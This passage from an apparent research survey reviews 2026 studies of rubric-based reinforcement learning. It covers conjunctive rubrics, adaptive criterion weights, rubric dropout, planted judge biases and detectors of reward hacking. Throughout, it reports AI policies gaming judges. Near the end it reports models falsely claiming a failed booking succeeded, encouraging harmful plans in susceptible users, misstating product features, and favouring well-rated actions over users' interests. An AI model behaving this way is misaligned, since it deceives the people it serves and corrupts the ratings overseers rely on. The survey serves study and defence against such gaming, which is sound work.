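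All-or-nothing credit does not seem essential, since a version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3. Putting all the criteria into one group gave 36.9, but coverage was lower, and about two thirds of the time all eight answers to a question received the same reward, so the program learned nothing from them. In all the successful versions, no single criterion earns credit by itself.

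The edits made before training help explain both the improvement and its limits. Under conjunctive rubrics, naming an item earned 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, and by even less under holistic scoring and verbatim grouping. These rules reduce the reward for superficial additions but penalize the loss of essential advice only lightly.

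Conjunctive rubrics also continue to reward added substance, and the answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Appropriateness stayed 17 points below its starting level. Combining conjunctive rubrics with a KL penalty of 0.01 gave a better compromise, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. The weighted sum under its strongest penalty had similar appropriateness but about two points less coverage.

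### Results outside medicine

The researchers compared the four domains using general criteria for appropriateness: whether an answer puts the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids redundancy and separates facts from uncertainty. The first two columns of figures show how training changed the appropriateness score, and the other two show how much edits raised the weighted sum before training.

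| Domain | Change, weighted sum | Change, conjunctive rubrics | Pay for naming an item | Pay for added substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, a criterion may require a model to derive a threshold energy, not just mention the term. Naming an item therefore earned no points, but extra material still raised the sum, and the answers became more complete and less focused. Verbatim grouping and holistic scoring recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for conjunctive rubrics. Both the wording of the criteria and the way they are aggregated therefore matter in science.

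Whether the science answers became worse depends on how much one values completeness. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model's in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model's answer in 15 pairs and the untrained model's in 151. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, but disagreed on whether training with conjunctive rubrics had improved the untrained model.

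Writing improved under every rule. The researchers do not establish why, but they suggest that a writing model may work new material into the text instead of appending it. The sum rewarded extra material in writing too, so the edits alone do not predict where training will do harm. The science rubrics also had far fewer criteria than the others, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

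No clinicians assessed the trained models' answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average physician's was 0.65. This supports using it as a substitute for clinicians, although it was weaker on complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. The tests also covered only single answers, whereas a doctor would normally ask questions before giving advice.

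### Credit that depends on other criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a remedy that keeps the criteria separate but makes the credit for one depend on others. For example, an answer should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it should be penalized for omitting a medical caution only if it gives medical advice. A plain sum doesn't account for these dependencies. In their method, GEAR, a language model draws a graph of them for each rubric before training starts.

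The program works through the graph from the basic criteria to the dependent ones and adjusts the judge's score p for each criterion:

q = p · product over prerequisites of (qj + (1 − qj)·λj)

Here qj is the adjusted score of prerequisite j, and λj is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. λj is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. If the judge gives 0.9 for the use of evidence, but factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, has an adjusted score of only 0.1, the adjusted score for the use of evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

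Lv and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Training with the graph instead of a plain sum raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. It also reduced the credit and penalties counted despite a failed prerequisite, from 0.0922 to 0.0032 of the rubric's positive points per case. In blind comparisons, human evaluators preferred the graph-trained model's answers 72.9% of the time, excluding ties.

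The structure of the graph matters, since randomly rearranging its links gave a slightly worse result on the medical benchmark than using no graph. But writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping a plain sum gave about half of the improvement, so better wording and better aggregation partly substitute for each other.

A strict version, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, scored 64.0 and 64.1, below the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. The strict version lets a mistaken verdict on one criterion cancel the credit for others, whereas in verbatim grouping, which succeeded, the judge gives one verdict on a whole group. *CARE* (2026) is stricter still and multiplies the entire weighted score by zero if an answer violates any rule against known forms of gaming, so wrongly finding one violation would reduce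 the whole score to zero.

The graph method's benchmark scores come from rubrics, and the human evaluators judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, without expert checks of the facts. A higher score shows that the graph is a better training reward than the sum by that standard, but it does not rule out a decline in qualities that the rubrics omit, such as the decline that the physician criteria exposed. The graph can also miss dependencies, and the model still receives full credit where it does. People checked 180 of the graph's links and found 91.7% of them valid, but they did not look for missing ones.

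## Training experiments in which the weights adapt

At any point in training, a rubric with fixed weights puts much of its weight on criteria that teach the model nothing. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of answers from two models on 1,300 prompts. Depending on the model and the dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were passed by every answer in a group, and another 20–33% were passed by none. Neither kind of criterion produces the differences between answers that training relies on. The weight people had assigned to a criterion was almost unrelated to whether it separated the answers.

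One response is to shift weight during training toward the criteria on which the model's answers differ. The model's behaviour then helps set the weights, so experiments with this method come closest to testing whether optimised weights make an AI system's score easier to game.

### Weights that follow disagreement

Tyagi and colleagues call their method POW3R. For each criterion, it calculates the standard deviation of the pass/fail results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. This is 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers pass and about 0.22 for one that 5% pass. POW3R divides each standard deviation by the average for the criterion's category, such as completeness, then averages the result with 1 and keeps this factor between 0.67 and 1.5. If these two criteria make up a category and people gave them equal weights, the factors are 1.20 and 0.80, so the criteria end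 up with 60% and 40% of the category's weight. The factors move only a fifth of the way to their new values at each update, and every category keeps the same total weight.

*Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, introduces DIVA ("discriminative variance weighting"), which applies the same idea to graded scores. It weights each checklist item by how much its scores vary across the answers.

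A modest shift in weights can affect learning considerably, because criteria on which verdicts disagree already contribute more variance to the reward and now also get more weight. If the verdicts are independent, the criterion with the 50% pass rate produces 84% of the reward variance that comes from this pair under equal weights, and 92% with POW3R's factors. The reweighting therefore adds to the advantage that easier criteria already have in a plain sum.

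However, when the pass rate climbs from 50% to 95%, the variance falls back to 0.0475 and the criterion loses its extra weight. If a shortcut fools the judge on one criterion, that criterion would thus gain weight while the model is learning the shortcut and lose weight once most answers use it. But when all the answers use it, nothing in the score pushes the model to unlearn it. *RuACT* (2026) points out that no weight can restore a signal from a criterion on which all the answers agree. In its medical training run, all the answers agreed on 61% of the criteria judged.

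Variance also cannot distinguish real differences between answers from errors by the judge. *EvoRubric* (2026) warns that a criterion that separates answers well may encode an unsupported requirement, so it combines variance with a check that the criterion is valid. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge would affect where POW3R moves the weight.

### Long training under two judges

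Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them every 20 rounds on other benchmarks. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench. The science test was 368 scholarly questions from the ResearchQA benchmark that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, gave the reference score.

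With fixed weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference and proxy scores on the medical test both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 rounds, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by round 600. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. A constant bias in the reference judge could not make the two scores diverge in this way, but errors that grew as the answers changed could.

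The researchers then trained the same model on the medical data with POW3R. The table gives averages over rounds 400 to 600, except for the peak.

| | Fixed weights | POW3R |
|---|---|---|
| Peak reference score | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Reference score | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Overclaim | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| Gap between proxy and reference | 40.3 | 40.2 |

Overclaim here is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects. The reweighted model had a lower reference score at every checkpoint compared. This difference arose during the decline, since the peaks were almost equal, but most of the decline also happened with fixed weights. The gap between the two judges' scores did not grow, because the reweighted model's proxy score was also about a point lower. The evidence of extra gaming is therefore the overclaim and the lower reference score.

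Yang and colleagues suggest that weighting by variance concentrates the pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. This is a conjecture, because their results do not show which criteria gained weight. An experiment by Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, makes it more plausible. They took answers that had received credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving only generic statements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit in 82% of cases. If verdicts depend so little on content, differences between them may well come from phrasing.

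The comparison used one run with POW3R and one with fixed weights, at one model size and in medicine only. When Yang and colleagues repeated another medical configuration, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3.1-point difference is more than twice the 1.2-point difference between POW3R and fixed weights.

Their version of POW3R also differed from the original. The training rubrics had no category labels, so the program reweighted all the criteria in a rubric together. It left out the smoothing and calculated the weights from the same answers it was about to score. The weights therefore responded faster to the policy than Tyagi and colleagues intended.

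### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the remedy Yang and colleagues propose, also changes the weights in every round, but the model's behaviour does not affect them. The method removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric, keeping at least three, and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose an answer leads its group's average by 10 points and each criterion has an even chance of removal. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it will be 10 points in some rounds and zero in others, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. If the lead comes from ten criteria worth one point each, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is only about 1.6. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion than for answers that are better in many ways.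 Yang and colleagues regard this as the intuition behind the method and do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

The table shows the average reference score, in percent, over rounds 400 to 600 when the program drops none, about 30%, or about 50% of the criteria.

| Model size | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
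| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are more convincing than those in medicine. In medicine, the 4-billion-parameter model's 26.2% comes from the configuration that the researchers ran twice, and the second run scored 23.1%, no better than using the full rubric. Dropout hardly changed the peaks, but it slowed the decline that followed. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data, the advantage persisted, which suggests that dropout had not merely delayed the collapse.

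The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. In science, with half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate on criteria that require a comparison rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, according to the reference judge. In medicine, its pass rate on communication rose by only half a percentage point.

When 60% of the criteria were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score fell to 27.7%, below the result for the full rubric. With 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% dropped, it had been 28.7%, 29.2%, 28.5% and 30.1%. Yang and colleagues had expected such a drop once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Overclaim at 60% was still lower than with the full rubric, so a model can receive less undeserved credit yet give worse answers.

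Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If ordinary dropout removes each criterion with 50% probability, a requirement stated in three criteria disappears completely only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Compared with ordinary dropout at 50%, Block Dropout raised the reference score by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine, and it reduced overclaim in all six comparisons. The largest medical gain again involves the 4-billion model and comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher.

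### Studies in which chosen weights helped

In their own experiments, Tyagi and colleagues got better results with POW3R. They trained three models on HealthBench and three on their own collection of 10,000 tasks with images, averaging three runs for each setting. On HealthBench's hard subset, Qwen3-4B scored 29.6 with a plain weighted sum, 30.5 when each category had equal weight, and 32.7 with POW3R. Equal category weights thus account for almost a third of POW3R's gain over the plain sum. All six models had their highest average rubric score with POW3R, and on the image tasks it reached given scores in a quarter to two fifths of the training time. But on HealthBench, two of the three models gave slightly fewer perfect answers with POW3R than with one of the fixed-weight rules.

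GPT-5.4-nano judged the training answers and GPT-5.4-mini the test answers, so the reference judge was a larger model from the same family. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit in 70% of cases after the required content was deleted, which makes it a weak check on undeserved credit. The image models were also tested on six outside benchmarks, where the gains were small but did not depend on the rubrics. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scored 73.2 on the mathematics benchmark MathVista with POW3R and 72.2 with the plain sum.

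*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead weights criteria by importance. A language model compares the criteria for a prompt in pairs and picks the more important one. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree. A standard calculation then turns the comparisons into weights. For example, if a win means twice the weight, a criterion that beats two tied criteria gets 0.5, and the other two get 0.25 each. The OECD handbook describes much the same procedure for human experts. The policy cannot influence these weights because the program sets them before it receives any answer.

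With these weights, rubric scores matched preference labels more often than with equal weights on all six benchmarks tested, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then trained three models and tested them on outside benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answer beats a competitor's and can correct for length, the smallest model won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with importance weights. This is good evidence that sensible weights beat equal ones, though the comparison did not include weights that respond to the policy.

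Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, does let the policy's errors change the weights, but within limits. It sorts criteria into groups that share a level of importance and a role. After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group, and the weights become

w = ω · exp(τ), with τ rising by η · (L − average L)

Here ω is the base weight for the level of importance, L is the group's failure rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. Groups that fail more often than average gain weight. If the base weights for the four levels were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could more than double or fall by more than half. Another rule prevents a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same type. This method, unlike variance weighting, puts the most weight on requirements that the policy fails every time.

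Fan and Yoon measured success partly by accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts. Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% with MetaRubric, up from 72.4% with a fixed rubric and ordinary training, and two other models gained 6.8 and 20.4 points. MetaRubric's lead over the best alternative training algorithm for each model was only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The adaptive weights do not account for the whole gain, because the method also rewrites criteria and gives credit only for content that the answer contains and supports. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once.

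When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric, the model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training. The rubric's final weights and wording evidently suited the model late in its training but were not a better measure of quality in general.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. An answer of quality z passes with probability

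P = Φ(a · (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The reward is the value of z that best explains the answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, with a pull toward the average. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the program updates it with the policy's latest verdicts.

The policy's behaviour therefore affects how much each criterion counts, but not in the same way as in POW3R. Under this model, the best weights for detecting small differences in quality are proportional to a·φ(a(z − b)) / (P(1 − P)), where φ is the normal density. Suppose two criteria have equal discrimination, and answers of a given quality pass the first 5% of the time and the second half the time. The first should then count 1.36 times as much as the second. In the earlier example, POW3R gave the harder criterion two thirds as much weight as the other. The calculation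 assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, which is doubtful when a rubric rewards both thoroughness and brevity.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored 75.5 on average across four datasets, compared with 73.8 for fixed weights, 74.7 for POW3R and 73.1 for DIVA, with one run each. For two other models, it did about as well as fixed weights. The paper describes using GPT-5.5 as the judge throughout and mentions no stronger reference judge. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, whose rubrics were not used in training, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.7 points. In a simulation with artificial judging errors, the method did better than a plain count of criteria when the errors were concentrated on some criteria. It did slightly worse when the judge was too lenient toward long answers, which suggests a limit to how well it handles gaming.

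### Why the results differ

An outside judge does not by itself explain why POW3R helped in some experiments and did harm in another.

| Test of variance weighting | Training judge | Evaluation judge | Fixed weights | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| Yazdani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
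| *RuACT*, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| *RuACT*, Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2 | 27.0 |

*RuACT* used its own version of POW3R as a baseline and an evaluation judge from a different family. It still found a slight advantage on average. For the smaller model, reweighting lowered both medical scores by less than a point and raised both science scores by a little more than a point.

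The amount of training fits the results better. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, POW3R fell behind mainly after the peak at about 240 rounds, and *RuACT* stopped at 200. Tyagi and colleagues trained for up to 664 rounds, but their learning rate was less than a third of Yang and colleagues', and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 held the policy close to the original model. Their scores were still rising late in training, so the policy may never have reached the stage at which the reference score falls. The studies used different software and batch sizes, so their rounds and penalties are not strictly comparable.

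The quality of the training judge may also matter. A method that rewards disagreement depends on the disagreement being real, and GPT-4o-mini is the judge that kept giving credit for deleted content. *CompoWorld* (2026), a system for training agents to work across several office services, mostly avoids this problem. It gives more weight to criteria the agent often fails, but programs check each criterion against the final state of the services, so persuasive wording does not help. Its agent improved by an average of 9.2 points across eight outside benchmarks, although this also includes the effect of supervised training on successful examples.

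The errors that weights can pick up also depend on what the weights are optimised for. Importance weights depend on the question and the rubric, so a policy cannot attract weight to a criterion by learning to fool the judge on it. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) fits the weights to the actual outcomes of past attempts by coding agents. This ties them to something other than the judge's opinion, but only while new attempts resemble the old ones. Variance weights depend entirely on the training judge's verdicts about the current policy. MetaRubric and the item-response method also use such verdicts, but MetaRubric limits how much the verdicts can change the weights, and the item-response method relies on an assumption about what the verdicts measure.

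None of these studies compared weighting rules under more than one training judge. Separating the effect of the weighting rule from that of the judge would take several runs of each combination of rule and judge, continued well past the peak of the reference score.

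## Experiments on systems that sway judges and users

Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the weights fixed and varied the judge, which shows how much undeserved credit a policy can get from a weak judge compared with a strong one. A policy usually gets such credit through exploitation, which means finding answers that the judge already overrates. Influence in the strong sense means changing the judge, or the user who gives the rating, so that the same answer gets a higher mark than before. Most experiments so far show exploitation.

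### One training judge and three reference judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on weighted rubrics, so the score was a composite. They ran the training four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) separately in medicine and in science. The reference was a panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in the training. Each agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority on 92% of criteria in both domains.

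To measure gaming, the researchers tested each policy on 300 questions every 25 rounds. They first identified the new credits, meaning the criteria that the training judge credited in this test but not in the previous one. Then they checked which of these all three panel members rejected. The exploitation rate is

weight of the new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

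If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and every panel member rejects the credit for the one worth 7, the exploitation rate is 7/20, or 35%. This is a cautious estimate because a credit does not count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

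The rate can rise even if a policy is not getting better at fooling the judge. As training continues, the policy runs out of new criteria that it can learn to actually meet, so errors would make up a growing share of new credits even if their number stayed the same. If the judge's verdict on a criterion keeps changing, the credit also counts as new each time it returns. HealthBench, which the researchers did not use in training, provides stronger evidence of real harm. The medical policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score, 0.293, after 200 rounds and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run.

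Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of error:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that was not there. An answer to the car accident question might mention both pains, for example, and get credit for explaining how they are connected.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or any text on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

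The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This pattern is consistent with the policy exploiting existing weaknesses by writing more answers of the kind that the judge already misread.

### A warning signal from the policy

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to check the answers at every test, so the researchers also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If these averages are −1.2 and −0.9, for example, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the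 rubric much as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 rounds of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer watching the gap could therefore have stopped training at about the right time without paying for a panel.

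The gap does not identify which criteria the policy is gaming. It also cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out, because its standard is the policy's own response to the rubric. In medicine with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### Why a stronger judge was not enough

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The same three judges made both sets of choices, so a lack of judging skill does not explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

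The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or off the point.

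Even a perfect judge would not deduct points for a fault that no criterion mentions. In this part of the gaming, the system shifts its effort toward what is scored, as in the earlier experiments on compensation.

With the stronger judge, overall quality, as the judges rated it without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Judge errors therefore seem to account for more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science. The cause of the rest is less certain, because the researchers did not train on a rubric with more criteria for correctness and brevity.

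### Biases planted in a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases, and it is hard to tell which of them a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they plant one known bias at a time. The reward is

biased score = clean score + α·b

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. The features are specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The reward is thus a composite of two indicators, and α is the weight on b, the worthless one.

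The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with an α of 0.5 on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions, and on HealthBench. They counted gaming as having started in the round when the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature led to gaming. The model did not learn to use the blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because its answers there had these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

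| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (round) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

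Training without a planted bias gave benchmark scores of 33.3 for VerInstruct and 47.4 for HealthBench, compared with 31.7 and 42.8 for the untrained model. All six models trained with a planted bias scored lower than the clean ones, but two of the six, both HealthBench models, still scored slightly higher than the untrained model. Gaming can therefore cancel part of the improvement from training without reversing it.

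The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, measured over the first 60 rounds, before any gaming. Within each dataset, the policy was quickest to exploit the features with the highest ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good work they accompany. However, there are only six cases, and the pattern is less regular across datasets. On VerInstruct, the specific words had a higher ratio than on HealthBench, but the policy took longer to exploit them.

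This matters for weights fitted to past data. A builder who studied the early answers would have learned to distrust self-praise, which the policy was slow to exploit. The builder would have found little reason to distrust the words and blessings that the policy exploited first, because their ratios were close to 1.

Once gaming had started, most of the features spread quickly. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, which was also harder for Qwen3-4B to produce on request, with a success rate of 66% compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the weight α did not speed up its spread, which took about 140 rounds to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

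Researchers can also use the known starting points to test detectors. One AI agent compared early and late answers, without access to the clean scores or the planted bias, and found all six starting points with a combined error of 120 rounds. Monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six.

In CHERRL, the judge has a deliberate weakness and never changes. A more capable judge may have weaknesses that are harder for people to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on judges that reason before scoring did well with a stronger reference judge by learning to deceive that judge too. A high reference score is therefore not always evidence of quality, even when the reference judge does not score the training answers.

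### A judge that shares the conversation

An older experiment comes closer to changing the judge. In Pan, He and colleagues (2024), *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays and another copy marked them and gave advice. The essays went through five rounds of revision, without any training of the model. The rubric covered conventions (such as grammar), depth, detail and style, but the judge also gave an overall mark directly instead of calculating it from those four criteria.

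The judge's marks rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last revision had made the essays worse. The researchers also gave the essays to a copy of the judge that could not see the conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The earlier conversation therefore changed the mark that the same model, using the same rubric, gave the same essay. This change in the judge is temporary, since a fresh conversation removes it.

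The author alone may not have caused the change, because the judge could also see its own earlier advice and marks. The inflation also lost statistical significance when author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds, even though one of them then saw more of the conversation. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same context come to misread the rubric in the same way. For GPT-3.5, human and model marks both kept rising only on conventions. GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and the human marks for its later revisions were also rising.

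### Human evaluators

People also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which models answered questions about a story and argued for their answers. The training reward was a single score from a reward model. After this training, the error rate of human evaluators judging the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model made for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one.

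Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model was not given the story. This left the policy little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared.

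They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or test the other reward model. The gaming also disappeared when they used the newer model and cut the stories as before, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original result seems to depend heavily on its setup, so it is weak evidence that ordinary training on evaluators' marks teaches models to mislead. Even if the result is correct, it shows a policy exploiting what evaluators could not check, without changing the evaluators.

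### Simulated users

Training on users' reactions gives a model more opportunity to sway its raters than training on paid evaluators' marks, because the model can use the conversation to learn about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B only on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

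In one setting, the user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, therapy-like setting, 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful plans. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encourage their plans, while responding properly to the other 98%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. In both settings, the model exploited weaknesses that the users already had.

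A third setting involves influence in the strong sense, because the model raised its ratings by changing what the user did. The simulated user is undecided about a harmful step, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead, and those who did gave higher ratings later in the conversation. However, Williams and colleagues wrote the simulation so that the harmful choice led to a good experience, and they call this setup unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to influence users this way when doing so raises its ratings, but not how common such opportunities are among real people.

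Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a more ordinary version of the problem, in which an assistant helps a simulated shopper choose among three products and is rewarded according to the shopper's immediate rating of the service. The researchers measured the shopper's real benefit separately. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks what the shopper needs. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the shopper buys a suitable one for $500, the benefit is 0.8.

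During training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. One trained assistant told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. The shopper's verdict depends on what they expect from the purchase, and the assistant's words shape that expectation. This lies between exploitation and strong influence, because the assistant changes the shopper's beliefs about the purchase but not their standard for judging it. When the simulated shoppers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a verdict, training raised both satisfaction and real benefit.

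### Agents that remember their ratings

A rating can also change a system during use, without retraining. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents a memory of earlier actions and the feedback on them, which was again a single signal. In 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings over the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time when they had these memories, and never when they didn't.

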